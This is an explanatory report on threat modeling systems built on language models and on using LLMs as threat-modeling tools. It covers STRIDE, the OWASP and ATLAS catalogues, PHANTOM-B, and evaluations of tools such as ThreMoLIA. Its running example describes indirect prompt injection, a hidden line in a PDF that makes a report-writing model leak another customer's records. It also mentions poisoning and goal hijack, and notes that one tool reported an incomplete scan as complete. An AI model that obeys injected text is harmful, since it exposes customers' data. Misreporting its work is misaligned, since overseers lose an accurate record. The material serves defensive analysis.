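# Using language models to threat model systems built on language models

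## Threat modeling and what changes when the system contains a language model

Threat modeling is the structured analysis of a system to find what could go wrong with its security and decide what to do about it. The written result is called a threat model. Engineers prefer to do this at the design stage, because a flaw in a design costs less to fix than one in a running product. Security teams now give parts of the work to large language models (LLMs), and the products they analyze often contain LLMs too.

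Adam Shostack, a security consultant who spent years on threat modeling at Microsoft, boiled the practice down to four questions. Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, words the first as "What are we working on?" and the second as "What can go wrong?" The third asks how the team will deal with the problems it has found, and the fourth asks whether it did the work well.

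He chose the wording carefully. "Working on", rather than "building", keeps the analysis on the part of the system that the team can still change easily. People who know no security vocabulary can answer "What can go wrong?" The third question covers more than repairs, because a team can reduce a risk, drop the feature that causes it, accept it or transfer it to someone else. The last question is whether the work found what mattered and was worth the time. Over time, a team can also check whether penetration tests and incident reports turn up fewer problems than before.

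### Data flow diagrams, trust boundaries and STRIDE

Most teams answer "What are we working on?" with a data flow diagram, which shows the system's processes (running programs), its data stores (files and databases), the outside parties that interact with it, and the data flows between them. Hernan, Lambert and colleagues (2006), in *Threat Modeling*, a Microsoft article that became a standard account of the method, add a dotted line for each trust boundary, where data or control passes between parts that the team trusts to different degrees. They concede that this is the most subjective element of the diagram. They also offer rules of thumb for catching a bad diagram, such as checking that every data store has both a writer and a reader. The first diagram of their own sample system broke that rule because it showed a sales database with no readers, which the customer had not thought to mention.

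STRIDE, a mnemonic for six kinds of threat, is the classic aid for answering "What can go wrong?" The definitions below follow Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Tool threats*, and the last two columns come from Hernan and colleagues.

| Category | What happens | Property it breaks | Where to look for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Someone uses another person's identity | Authentication | Processes, outside parties |
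| Tampering | Someone maliciously changes data | Integrity | Processes, stores, flows |
| Repudiation | Someone denies an action and nobody can prove otherwise | Non-repudiation | Processes, outside parties |
| Information disclosure | Data reaches people who should not see it | Confidentiality | Processes, stores, flows |
| Denial of service | Valid users lose access | Availability | Processes, stores, flows |
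| Elevation of privilege | A user gains rights beyond their own | Authorization | Processes |

The analyst goes through the diagram element by element and asks, for each category that applies, how it could happen there.

### An example: the report service

Suppose a company sends its business customers market reports on request. A customer emails a question, usually with a PDF attached. A language model reads both, looks up the customer's record and writes the report. This example simplifies a real system at a small firm, which Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) analyzed in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*.

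The service has four processes. The mail intake receives each message, extracts the text of the PDF and puts everything into a message store. The report writer, made up of the language model and the code that calls it, takes the text from the message store, queries the customer records and drafts the report. The mail sender delivers the draft. The records editor lets the company's account managers update the customer records. The service also has two stores (messages and customer records), two outside parties (customers and account managers) and nine flows, counting the query to the records and the answer separately.

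One trust boundary separates the customers from the company, and incoming emails and outgoing reports both cross it. A second belongs between the report writer and the customer records, since the report writer handles text from strangers and needs only one customer's record at a time. The company runs the model on its own servers. If it called an outside provider instead, the diagram would need another party and another boundary. The team would also have to worry about what each call discloses, as Shostack + Associates' *Strategy for threat modeling AI* points out.

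Spoofing applies to the incoming email, because the sender line is easy to forge. A competitor can write in a customer's name and ask for that customer's report. Sending reports only to the address on file stops the crude version of this attack. Information disclosure applies to the flow from the customer records to the report writer. If the query can name any customer, a single bug can put customer B's orders into customer A's report. The fix is a query that can return only the record of the customer who wrote in.

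Neither threat depends on the system containing a language model, and a careful engineer would have found both in 2006. But the procedure is laborious, which is why people want to automate it. This small diagram requires 61 separate checks under the table above (six for each process, three for each store and flow, two for each outside party). The original system, with 10 processes, 7 stores, 27 flows and 2 outside parties, requires 166.

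### What the language model adds

Suppose an attacker who is a genuine customer sends a PDF with a line of white text on a white background, asking for another customer's order history to be added to the report. No human reader would notice the line, but the mail intake extracts it along with everything else. The model then receives the company's instructions, the email and the contents of the PDF as a single sequence of text. Nothing in that sequence reliably forces the model to treat the company's text as instructions and the PDF as material to read. If the model queries the other customer's record and copies the answer into the draft, the mail sender delivers it to the attacker.

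This is prompt injection, in which a language model receives text as data but follows it as an instruction. Shostack (2026), in *PHANTOM-B*, compares it to SQL injection, an old attack in which a database runs a user's input as a command. The attacks have a similar cause, but the comparison is misleading about the fix. A programmer can stop SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately. A language model has no such second channel, and Shostack calls prompt injection "currently unsolvable". He also distinguishes direct injection, which the attacker types into a chatbot, from indirect injection, such as the hidden line in the PDF, which the attacker plants in a document, image or web page for the model to read.

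The attack also exposes a weakness in how analysts use trust boundaries. Many methods concentrate on flows that cross a boundary and skip the ones inside it. In this attack, the dangerous text crosses the outer boundary once, as an ordinary attachment, and then sits in the company's own message store. It starts to act as an instruction when it flows from the store to the report writer, but that flow lies wholly inside the company, so an analyst in a hurry would pass over it. Hernan and colleagues argued for examining internal flows too, at lower priority, because anything can fail. Internal flows that end at a language model need a higher priority than that.

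A language model's output also varies from run to run, because the software usually samples each word from a probability distribution, so one clean test is weak evidence that an attack won't work. If the hidden line works in 2% of attempts and the attempts are independent, a tester who tries it ten times has about an 82% chance of seeing nothing, while an attacker who sends a hundred such PDFs has about an 87% chance of at least one success. After an incident, the same variation may keep defenders from reproducing the output they are investigating.

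In conventional software, the code fixes which process calls which store, and the arrows on the diagram show those calls. In many LLM systems, the model is an agent that chooses which tools to call, and with what inputs, over several steps. An arrow from an agent to a database then shows only that the call is possible. Whether the agent makes the call depends on the text the model has just read, including text from strangers. If the report writer has a general tool for sending email, it could send customer records to any address.

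How the analyst draws the language model therefore matters. Nagaraja and Bahsi (2025), in *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System*, considered drawing theirs as a data store, which would have meant looking for tampering, repudiation, disclosure and denial of service. They chose to draw it as a process, which added spoofing and elevation of privilege. For the report writer, elevation of privilege leads most directly to the PDF attack, in which a customer with no right to other people's records gets them through a component that has that right.

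### The threat catalogues

STRIDE is general by design, and several organizations publish lists of threats specific to language models. The best known is the Top 10 for LLM Applications from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit foundation. OWASP (2026) released the current edition in August and drew on thousands of recorded incidents for it. SC Media's *OWASP Updates Top 10 Security Risks for LLM Applications* gives the order:

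1. prompt injection
2. sensitive information disclosure
3. excessive agency (more functions, permissions or autonomy than the task needs)
4. supply chain risks
5. data and model poisoning
6. unbounded consumption (uncontrolled use that runs up costs or blocks service)
7. misinformation
8. hidden context exposure (leaks of system prompts and other text not meant for users)
9. vector and embedding weaknesses (flaws in the search layer that feeds documents to a model)
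10. improper output handling

The ranking combines expert judgment with incident data, which differ sharply on the top entry, prompt injection. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, it would not make the list on raw incident counts alone. OWASP's explanation is that teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach the public record. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if experts overrated the threat. Either way, it makes sense to assume that the model will sometimes follow the wrong instructions and to limit what it can reach when it does. In the report service, this means having ordinary code pass the customer number from the mail intake to the lookup, so that the model never chooses it. A hidden line could still distort a report, but it could no longer cause the service to fetch another customer's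 record.

Entry numbers change between editions, so a threat model that cites one also needs to include the year. "LLM06" meant sensitive information disclosure in the edition that Nagaraja and Bahsi used, excessive agency in the 2025 edition and unbounded consumption in the 2026 edition.

In December 2025 OWASP added a separate list for agents, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, as a companion to its LLM list, arguing that systems that act bring a different class of threats (OWASP, 2025). *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) describes the entries: goal hijack, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, agentic supply chain vulnerabilities, unexpected code execution, memory and context poisoning, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of human trust, and rogue agents. It cites real incidents for most of these.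 One is EchoLeak, a goal hijack in which hidden prompts made an office assistant leak data, much as the PDF does in the example.

MITRE ATLAS is a larger and more technical resource. MITRE, a US non-profit research organization, also maintains ATT&CK, a reference work on how attackers operate, and ATLAS is its counterpart for AI. Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) describes it as a knowledge base of adversaries' tactics and techniques against machine learning pipelines, LLM applications and agents. MITRE's *Secure AI v2 Release* (2026) reports more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and a move to monthly updates. ATLAS and the OWASP lists overlap only partly. Nagaraja and Bahsi mapped an earlier OWASP list onto ATLAS and found no direct equivalent for insecure output handling, excessive agency or overreliance. The 2026 OWASP list includes mappings to ATLAS and eight other frameworks.

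Shostack's PHANTOM-B, published in July 2026, is much smaller. He built it as a STRIDE for the LLM parts of a system, short enough for a wallet card, and each letter stands for a threat to look for:

- **P**rompt injection: the hidden line in the PDF.
- **H**allucination: the report contains a sales figure that appears in no record.
- **A**nthropomorphization: the designers treat the model as a conscientious colleague and expect "do not reveal other customers' data" to bind it.
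- **N**on-explainability: a customer disputes a conclusion, and nobody can establish how the model reached it. Asking the model yields a plausible story.
- **T**raining issues: the model learned from bad or deliberately poisoned data. Shostack cites research in which about 250 documents were enough to poison models of very different sizes.
- **O**ver-reliance: reports go out unread because checking them takes time.
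- **M**issing security engineering: everything conventional that the team skipped, such as updates to the PDF reader.
- **B**iases: the reports treat some groups of customers unfairly.

Several of these eight categories need no attacker, and two (anthropomorphization and over-reliance) are mistakes by people. PHANTOM-B therefore defines threats more broadly than STRIDE does, and reviewers who disagree about that definition will disagree about which findings count as real. Shostack intends the categories as prompts for finding specific problems, so it doesn't matter much which one a finding ends up under. He rates PHANTOM-B easier to use than ATLAS or the OWASP list in a comparison table, but he designed PHANTOM-B himself.

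### Ordinary application security, or something new?

Novack, in *Threat Modeling AI Systems*, reports that security practitioners tend to fall into two camps. One holds that there is "nothing new here" and adds a checklist to its existing process, while the other wants entirely new frameworks. Novack places himself between the two.

There are good reasons to keep using existing threat modeling methods, since an LLM system is mostly software. In *LLM in the Middle*, a systematic review of threats to such systems, Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025) find that they inherit the threats of common applications and add their own. Shostack maintains that data flow diagrams need no new symbols for language models. Shostack + Associates' *Threat Modeling LLMs* (2026) complains of teams that work through an AI catalogue only to rediscover what STRIDE already covers. The opposing argument is that familiar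 categories do not lead people to unfamiliar attacks. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues call methods such as STRIDE insufficient for the risks of generative AI. Sotiropoulos and colleagues go further, writing that the nature of security changed forever once AI began to act.

The PDF attack suggests that the disagreement is about what analysts need to know rather than the method they follow. The attack lets one customer read another's orders, which is information disclosure in STRIDE. Anyone who knows the trick can classify it in seconds, but the category would not bring the trick to mind for an analyst who had never heard of it. Analysts therefore need new knowledge to answer "What can go wrong?" They also need new remedies, since no filter on the model's input can be relied on to stop every attempt. The four questions and the diagram stay the same, so a team that already does threat modeling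 can keep its method, but it cannot assume that its people know what to look for.

### Measuring a list of threats

Hernan and colleagues wrote in 2006 that there was no well-established way to measure the quality of a threat model. Studies of generated threat models now mostly use two measures, coverage and precision. Coverage, also called recall, is the share of a reference list that the generated threats include. The list contains either threats identified by experts or known vulnerabilities. Precision is the share of the generated threats that reviewers judge real and relevant.

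Suppose experts list 20 threats to the report service and a tool generates 40. Twelve of the 40 each match a different threat on the experts' list. Reviewers accept those twelve and six more that the experts had not thought of, and reject the other 22 as wrong, irrelevant or repeated. Coverage is 12 out of 20, or 60%. Precision is 18 out of 40, or 45%.

Precision and coverage each mean little on their own. The six extra threats don't raise coverage, although they may be the most valuable part of the output. A stricter scorer who accepts only matches with the experts' list would put precision for the same output at 12 out of 40, or 30%. Coverage also depends on the quality of that list. If the experts had forgotten prompt injection, a tool could miss it too and still score 100%. A tool can also usually raise its coverage just by producing more threats, but then someone has more to read.

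### Two tasks that are easy to confuse

"AI threat modeling" can mean threat modeling an LLM system or using an LLM to do threat modeling. Three engineers who sketch the report service on a whiteboard and go through STRIDE are threat modeling an LLM system, without using AI in the analysis. Someone who pastes the design of a payroll database into a chatbot and asks for threats is using an LLM to threat model a system that may contain no AI. In Shostack + Associates' categories for uses of AI, the report service is AI for business value, and the chatbot is AI for defense or for software development.

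*ThreMoLIA* (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, 2025) proposes using a language model to help threat model applications that themselves integrate language models. The process starts from a data flow diagram based on the design documents, then applies STRIDE, the OWASP list or ATLAS. The application is the target system, and the model that examines it is the analyzing model. The rest of this report covers this combination.

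## Describing the system to the analyzing model

An analyzing model has learned a lot about software in general from its training data, but its only information about the report service is what somebody supplies. That can be a written description, a diagram, answers to questions, or the source code. Each of these leaves out different things, so many tools accept several. STRIDE GPT, an open-source tool that writes STRIDE threat models, accepts free text, a picture of the architecture, a diagram drawn in its own editor, or a whole repository.

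Giving the model more information about the system usually helps. In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) gave the ThreMoLIA tool a data flow diagram of VulnBank, a practice application with 63 known vulnerabilities. The resulting threats covered 46 of them. Adding project documentation raised the count to 54. Adding still more lowered it to 52, but the last two sets of threats together covered 58.

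### Free text and invented context

The quickest route is to write a paragraph about the product. Such a paragraph holds whatever the writer thought worth mentioning, which is usually what the product is for. The owner of the report service might write: "Customers email us questions, often with a PDF attached. Our AI looks up their account and emails them a report." Both sentences are true, and neither settles whether the language model itself can send mail. In one design, the model writes a draft and ordinary code delivers it to the address on file. In another, the model is an agent with a general email tool and fills in the recipient itself. The two designs face different threats:

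| | Ordinary code sends the draft | The model has an email tool |
|---|---|---|
| Where a hidden line in a PDF can send data | The customer's address on file | Any address |
| Other mail an attacker can cause | None | Phishing or spam from the company's own domain |
| First thing to fix | The lookup that can return other customers' records | The tool: remove it or fix the recipient in code |

When a description fits more than one design, an experienced analyst would ask which is meant. An analyzing model that hasn't been told to ask will often pick one. This is invented context, in which the model fills a gap in the description with a plausible detail and then derives threats from it. *Threat Modeling with LLMs*, a 2026 blog post about a summer research project at Carnegie Mellon University, identifies invented context as the core problem with existing tools, including STRIDE GPT.

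Overlooking a real tool does more harm than inventing one. If the model assumes an email tool that doesn't exist, it lists a few threats involving an imaginary component, which anyone who knows the system can quickly strike out. If it assumes there is no email tool when there is one, the worst threat is missing from the list, and the team has no entry to correct. The model also misses threats when it assumes safeguards that don't exist. If it assumes that the mail intake verifies senders, for example, it will leave the forged email off its list.

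These guesses are easier to catch when the output begins with a description of the system. Shostack + Friends' *Claude Opus 4.7 and Threat Modeling* criticizes a published example in which a chatbot's threat model of a code sample opened with assets at risk and likely attackers, skipping the question "What are we working on?" Shostack calls the result "exactly credible enough to convince a non-expert". A developer will notice a wrong sentence about their own architecture much more easily than the same mistake implied by the wording of the ninth threat. STRIDE GPT now has an option to draft a data flow diagram from the description, let the user correct it, and then generate threats from the corrected version.

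### Diagrams

A diagram settles some of these questions in advance because it shows whether an arrow runs from the report writer to the mail sender. But if the diagram is a picture, a vision-language model (one that takes images as well as text) has to read the arrow correctly.

Current models read the boxes in a diagram almost perfectly, but they read the connections less well. In *Knossos and Ariadne*, Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked models to list every box and connection in 1,200 computer-generated diagrams, including food webs, circuits, workflows and computer networks. They scored the answers by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 both scored about 97% on boxes, and GPT-5.6 scored 81% on connections. On a separate set of real-world diagrams, the best connection scores were 81% for web-style diagrams and 69% for network-style ones.

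None of these were data flow diagrams, so the figures are only a guide. A model would score 78% if it listed nine flows for the report service and got seven right, but made up the other two and missed two real ones. If one of the missing flows runs from the message store to the report writer, the diagram can't show the PDF attack.

Part of the cause is technical. *EdgeFlow* (2026) explains that many vision models cut an image into patches of a fixed size, which can split a thin line or a small arrowhead across several patches. Accuracy also depends on the kind of diagram. In *Benchmarking and Evaluating VLMs for Software Architecture Diagram Understanding*, Ouyang, Jahangirova and colleagues (2026) tested older and mostly smaller models with questions about 154 diagrams, and the best model answered 70% correctly. Most models did best on database schemas and worse on diagrams that show how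 a request moves between services, which are closer to data flow diagrams.

The Carnegie Mellon researcher was more positive, estimating that Gemini 2.5 Pro read architecture diagrams well enough in 99% of cases. He admits he has no formal evidence, and the benchmarks he cites mostly test whether a model can answer questions about an image. Threat modeling requires the complete set of connections, and Guo and colleagues point out that a model can answer individual questions correctly while omitting or reversing other connections in the same diagram.

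Teams can supply the diagram as data so that the model doesn't have to read it from an image. STRIDE GPT's built-in editor saves diagrams in a text format, and ordinary code extracts the components, connections and trust boundaries from it. The tool's documentation says this gives the model much richer context than an image does.

Even if the model reads a diagram perfectly, the diagram may leave out information it needs. GitLab's *Threat Modeling HowTo* warns that a typical architecture diagram has no trust boundaries, so the model has to guess where they belong. An arrow from an agent to a mail server also doesn't show who chooses the recipient.

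### ASTRIDE: from picture to threats

*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that generates a list of threats to an agent system directly from a picture of it. The paper adds a seventh category to STRIDE, "A" for attacks specific to AI agents, which covers prompt injection, poisoned context or memory, unsafe use of tools, and subversion of the model's reasoning. The hidden line in the PDF would belong in this category.

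The tool first has three small vision-language models examine the diagram independently and list threats by component. The team had fine-tuned these models, training them further on examples of the task. Software then pastes the three lists into a prompt for gpt-oss, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. gpt-oss merges them into a single threat model, with a category, component, description and fix for each threat.

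The merging model receives only the three lists, not the diagram, so it can't restore a flow that all three vision models missed or check whether a component that one of them listed exists. Its prompt also describes the diagrams as including memory stores, tools and channels between agents, regardless of what they show. The report service has no channels between agents, so the prompt would give the model false information about it.

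Bandara and colleagues generated about 1,200 synthetic records of diagrams with threats attached for training and testing. Their evaluation has three parts. The first tracks the models' error during training, on both the training examples and held-back examples. The error on the held-back examples stayed higher, sometimes three times as high, which they take as a sign of overfitting (learning the training examples too closely to generalize well). The second shows sample outputs before and after fine-tuning. On one diagram, a Llama model flagged only prompt injection before fine-tuning, but also flagged context poisoning and unsafe tool use afterwards. The third shows the merged answer next to the three lists it combines.

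The ASTRIDE paper does not count how many of the threats were real or how many real threats the tool missed, and it does not compare the tool with human experts or other tools. Its conclusion that ASTRIDE significantly improves the accuracy of threat identification is therefore based only on the samples. Longer lists are weak evidence of accuracy, since a model trained on long lists of threats will produce long lists whether or not the threats are real.

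ASTRIDE may lose accuracy on diagrams drawn for real products, as the models of Guo and colleagues did. They too trained small models on synthetic diagrams, and the better one scored 92% for connections on new diagrams of the same kind. On the real-world diagrams it scored 69% and 53%, well below the best general-purpose models.

### Interviews

In an interview, the model asks about missing details instead of inventing them. The German IT firm inovex built a chatbot with instructions to ask only one or two questions at a time and not to invent information. inovex found that the chatbot had a pretty good picture of an application after about a dozen questions, but that it was hard to get it to investigate flaws in the logic of a particular business. At GitLab, an interviewing agent is the main way for staff to start a threat model. The agent asks about the feature, then drafts a data flow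 diagram and a table of threats, and the user confirms each threat. GitLab also requires the team that builds the feature to check that the description matches how the feature works. ReversingLabs describes a similar free assistant from OWASP, the Threat Advisor.

An interview is limited by what the developer knows. A developer who believes that the model has no email tool, because it had none last spring, will say so, and the mistake will seem reliable because it came from a person. The interviewing model can also make things up. *LLMREI* (2025) studied chatbots that interview people about what new software should do. In one test interview, a user asked what the project would cost, and the chatbot gave an estimate with no reliable basis.

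### The Carnegie Mellon project

The Carnegie Mellon researcher built his system around the interview and measured the result. A language model called the question generator interviews the developer, and a second one, the context judge, decides when the answers contain enough detail. For the report service, a good judge would continue the interview until someone had explained how the mail goes out. The system then drafts attacker profiles, entry points, assets and assumptions, all of which the developer verifies. The system also searches for chains of threats that run through several components, like the PDF attack.

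He tested the system, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, on a sample application from Amazon Web Services (AWS) that uses generative AI to produce newsletters. He scored the output against a reference threat model:

| Setup | Precision | Coverage | Coverage of machine-learning threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pipeline | 0.46 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| STRIDE GPT | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| Generated context and interview answers | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
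| Generated context only | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Interview answers only | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.20 |

The last three rows are ablations, which are runs with parts of the pipeline removed. "Generated context" appears to mean the drafted profiles, entry points, assets and assumptions.

The full pipeline looks at least twice as good as STRIDE GPT on every measure, but the scores are based on very few threats. The coverage values fit a reference list of about seven threats, since 0.86 is six out of seven and 0.43 is three out of seven. The machine-learning values fit a list of five, so a single threat moves a score by 14 or 20 percentage points. On the longer list, the pipeline beat STRIDE GPT by three threats. Even if the pipeline found everything STRIDE GPT found plus those three, two equally good tools that differed on three threats would have all three favor the same tool a quarter of the time.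 The precision values also suggest short outputs. The simplest counts that fit are 6 correct threats out of 13 for the full pipeline, 3 out of 21 for STRIDE GPT, and only three or four threats in total for each ablation.

With that caution, the ablations suggest that better context, including the interview answers, removed wrong threats. Generated context and interview answers together reached a coverage of 0.43, the same as STRIDE GPT, but their precision was 0.75 against 0.14. This would be expected if invented context had been producing the wrong threats. Coverage doubled only in the full pipeline, which adds both human verification and the search for chains, and the table doesn't separate their effects. The blog post also doesn't specify who wrote the reference threat model or who answered the interview questions. If one person did both, the answers may have steered the system toward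 the threats in the reference model.

Precision fell from 0.75 to 0.46 in the full pipeline. The researcher accepts this because missing a real threat is generally worse than flagging a false one.

He decided not to publish the work as a paper, first because of problems with the method. He writes that his sample was too small for the data to mean anything and that the evaluation measured the wrong thing. It measured precision and coverage, but a study with developers would be needed to find out whether they can produce a comparable threat model in less time.

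His second reason is that he expects better models to make the system unnecessary. He cites "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay in which Richard Sutton observed that building human knowledge into AI systems helps for a while, but general methods with more computing power work better in the end. The question generator and the context judge build in human knowledge to make up for a model's failure to gather context by itself. The researcher predicts that models will learn to ask good questions in an ordinary chat, and that agents will answer most of the questions themselves by reading the code. He suspects that a coding agent told to "threat model this system" would already match or beat his pipeline.

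### Reading the repository

Commercial tools now work much as he predicted. Codex Security, which OpenAI introduced in March 2026, analyzes a repository and generates a threat model that the team can edit, according to OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview*. It then uses the threat model to guide its search for vulnerabilities. OpenAI's *Improving the threat model* advises users to edit the threat model first when the findings seem off. It recommends naming entry points, untrusted inputs, trust boundaries, assumptions about authentication and the paths that sensitive data takes.

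Code is better evidence than a paragraph or a drawing for the question about email, because it shows whether the program gives the model a mail function. The agent still has to find the relevant code, and conventional static analysis, which traces calls through source code without running it, is little help. *ACaM* (2026) finds that such analysis cannot handle the step where the model chooses a tool unless someone represents that step explicitly. A tool's description could also mislead the agent if it doesn't match the code.

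An agent can also skip part of the system without anyone noticing. STRIDE GPT plans its analysis of a repository from a sample of the files. It used to take that sample in alphabetical order, so one large directory early in the alphabet could fill it. On crAPI, an OWASP practice application, this left two of the six services out of the plan, but the tool still reported the run as complete. Version 0.20 samples from every directory.

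Some facts about a system are not in its repository. OpenAI publishes threat modeling instructions for coding agents, which the skill registry Tessl reproduces as *security-threat-model*. They forbid the agent from claiming that a component, flow or control exists without evidence. They also require it to ask the user one to three questions about missing context, such as how the system runs in production, whether it is reachable from the internet, whether several customers share it and how sensitive its data is, and to wait for the answers before writing the final report. For the report service, the code would not show that some customers compete with one another, which is why a leaked order history is so damaging.

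*ThreatForest* (Leo, Dykyi and colleagues, 2026) combines code reading with human review. In this system, built at AWS, a scanning agent reads the file tree, the list of dependencies and the files that define the cloud infrastructure, then fills in a form covering services, authentication, data flows and deployment. Ordinary code checks that no field is empty, but it can't detect answers the agent guessed. A person can then correct the form, and an interviewing agent asks about whatever remains unclear.

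Invented context remained a problem even after a scan of the code. When a panel of language models graded the threats for seven sample applications, the most common defect was a reference to technology that the scan had not found. Some of these references may be correct, if the scan missed something, but the threats still did not match the description they were supposed to come from.

Leo and colleagues also compared their ten-stage system with a single conversation in which the same model had the same tools for reading code. The panel rated the threats from the single conversation higher, at 0.71 against 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1. The staged version was more thorough, with an average of 240 attack steps per application against 87. The stages added breadth but did not improve individual threats, which partly supports the Carnegie Mellon researcher's forecast.

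The forecast is most convincing for facts that are in the code. A long interview about those already looks like a waste of a developer's time, and an agent that can also read design documents and cloud settings will need to ask even less. But only a person can supply facts that nobody has written down, however capable the agent is. The interview will probably shrink to a few questions about those unwritten facts.

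### Keeping track of where each fact came from

Every way of producing the description leaves gaps, so it helps to record the basis for each statement in it. Apache Magpie (2026), a framework of agent skills for open-source maintainers, does this in its own threat model. It tags each claim as documented in a file that the maintainers wrote, confirmed by a maintainer, assumed as a cautious default, or inferred from the code. Magpie's maintainers may not dismiss a vulnerability report on the basis of an inferred claim, and their current policy rules out relying on assumed claims as well. By November 2026 they had replaced every inferred or assumed claim about Magpie's security properties, leaving 27 documented and 9 confirmed.

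Suppose the analyzing model reads the report service's code, finds no mail function, and concludes that the service's model cannot send mail. That conclusion is an inference, so under Magpie's rule the threat of customer records going to an outside address stays on the list until an engineer confirms that the service's model has no mail tool.

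## Generating the threats, and how many real ones are found

The simplest way to get a list of threats is to put a description of the system into a prompt that names a method. STRIDE GPT does this when the user supplies written text. Its default prompt, printed in Batista's (2025) master's thesis, *Assessing the Effectiveness of Large Language Models in Automated Threat Modeling*, tells the model to act as a security expert with more than 20 years' experience of STRIDE and to list three or four credible threats in each of the six categories. Every threat must reflect the details of the application and include a category, a scenario and a potential impact. The tool adds a few facts the user has entered, such as the type of application, the sensitivity of its data and whether it faces the internet.

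Matthew Adams, who wrote STRIDE GPT, told the podcast SE Radio in 2024 that the tool draws on the general security knowledge of whichever model the user connects. That knowledge comes from the model's training and doesn't include a company's own policies or how much risk it will accept. When the interviewer used the tool, it recommended multi-factor authentication for a hobby project that she thought didn't need it.

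The default prompt also largely determines the length of the list, because three or four threats in each of six categories make 18 to 24 for any system. In the report service, information disclosure can happen in 15 places (four processes, two stores and nine flows), but elevation of privilege can happen in only four. An equal quota for each category will tend to leave out disclosure threats and pad the shorter categories. A tool can avoid this by requesting threats for one element of the diagram at a time. The output is then more repetitive, because the same forged email can appear under the customer, the incoming flow and the mail intake.

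For the report service, the simple prompt might produce entries like these:

| Generated threat | Assessment |
|---|---|
| Spoofing: a competitor forges a customer's address and requests that customer's report | Real and specific |
| Tampering: an attacker who has taken over an account changes sensitive data | Too general to act on |
| Repudiation: a customer denies having requested a report | Real, but minor unless the company charges per report |
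| Information disclosure: an attacker reads other customers' documents in the vector database | Wrong, since the service has no vector database |
| Denial of service: a customer sends a 3,000-page PDF that ties up the report writer | Real and specific |
| Elevation of privilege: a hidden line in a PDF makes the model fetch another customer's record | Real and the most serious |

The tampering entry would fit almost any system. It meets none of the criteria that Verreydt, Van Landuyt and Raciti set for a useful description in *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions*: it should pinpoint the design flaw and propose a fix, argue why the threat matters, and fit the system at hand. Batista tried to get rid of such entries by adding one overly general example per category to the prompt and telling the model to replace anything similar.

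### Adding the catalogues and a second pass

The model will miss the PDF attack if it doesn't account for attacks on language models, so tools add threat catalogues to the prompt. According to the *STRIDE GPT* documentation, selecting "Generative AI application" adds the OWASP list for LLM applications, and selecting "Agentic AI application" adds the agent list as well. But an engineer could reasonably see the report service as an ordinary business application with one AI component, select another type, and leave out the most relevant catalogue.

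In the command-line version, the model uses short descriptions of the available catalogues to choose which ones to load, based on relevance. The tool also supplies official lists of ATT&CK and ATLAS technique identifiers and instructs the model to use only those, because models otherwise invent plausible identifiers.

A catalogue can also lead a model to list threats that don't apply to the system. A model that reads an entry on vector and embedding weaknesses may write a threat for it even if the system has no vector database, which is one way to get the imaginary one described above.

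The 2025 design paper *ThreMoLIA* describes a more elaborate approach, which draws on a database of threat catalogues, design documents and earlier threat models of the same or similar systems. The software converts each document and the user's request into vectors, lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It then adds to the prompt the documents whose vectors are closest to the request's. The paper warns that too much retrieved text can bury important details. That might explain why coverage fell slightly when the tool tested on VulnBank received still more documentation, but a difference of two vulnerabilities could easily be chance.

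A second pass then checks the generated threats. The 2025 design first checks their format, then applies metamorphic relations, which are rules about how the output should change when the input changes. These rules can be applied without knowing the right answer. For example, renaming the customer records store should not make the threats to it disappear. By the 2026 test, ThreMoLIA also used a language model to look for invented threats, which the software removed from the report. For the report service, this step should catch the vector database. But a checker that has only the description can't distinguish an invented component from a real one that the description omits, so this step may also remove real threats.

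Some tools rank the remaining threats. STRIDE GPT can have the model score each threat with DREAD, which stands for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Reproducibility is a poor fit for attacks on language models, because an instruction hidden in a PDF would score low if it rarely worked, even though an attacker can keep sending PDFs. A better measure is the chance that at least one of a realistic number of attempts succeeds.

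### ThreMoLIA against a rule-based tool

Leo and colleagues explain that automated threat modeling tools from before language models offer ready-made STRIDE threats based on each element's type and on which flows cross a trust boundary. The same diagram always produces the same list. In the report service, the incoming email crosses a boundary, so a rule can flag a forged sender, but the tool will flag the hidden line only if someone has written a rule for language models.

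In May 2026, Adamov and colleagues compared ThreMoLIA, running on GPT-5, with Microsoft's rule-based Threat Modeling Tool. They tested both on VulnBank and AzureGoat, a second deliberately vulnerable application that runs in Microsoft's cloud. They gave both tools diagrams and descriptions, and did not use the list of known vulnerabilities until scoring. An expert then counted a vulnerability as covered if at least one threat described it or the condition that makes it exploitable.

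| Application | Tool and input | Vulnerabilities covered |
|---|---|---|
| AzureGoat | ThreMoLIA | 7 of 7 |
| AzureGoat | Microsoft's tool | 4 of 7 |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, no added documentation | 46 of 63 (73%) |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, some documentation | 54 of 63 (86%) |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, more documentation | 52 of 63 (83%) |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, last two combined | 58 of 63 (92%) |
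| VulnBank | Microsoft's tool | 35 of 63 (56%) |

VulnBank includes an AI customer support feature with 10 known vulnerabilities. The best ThreMoLIA configurations found all 10, while Microsoft's rule-based tool found none. Of the 53 vulnerabilities in the rest of the application, ThreMoLIA's combined output covered 48 and Microsoft's tool covered 35. Microsoft's tool did cover every flaw in two familiar areas, session management and the code that runs in the user's browser.

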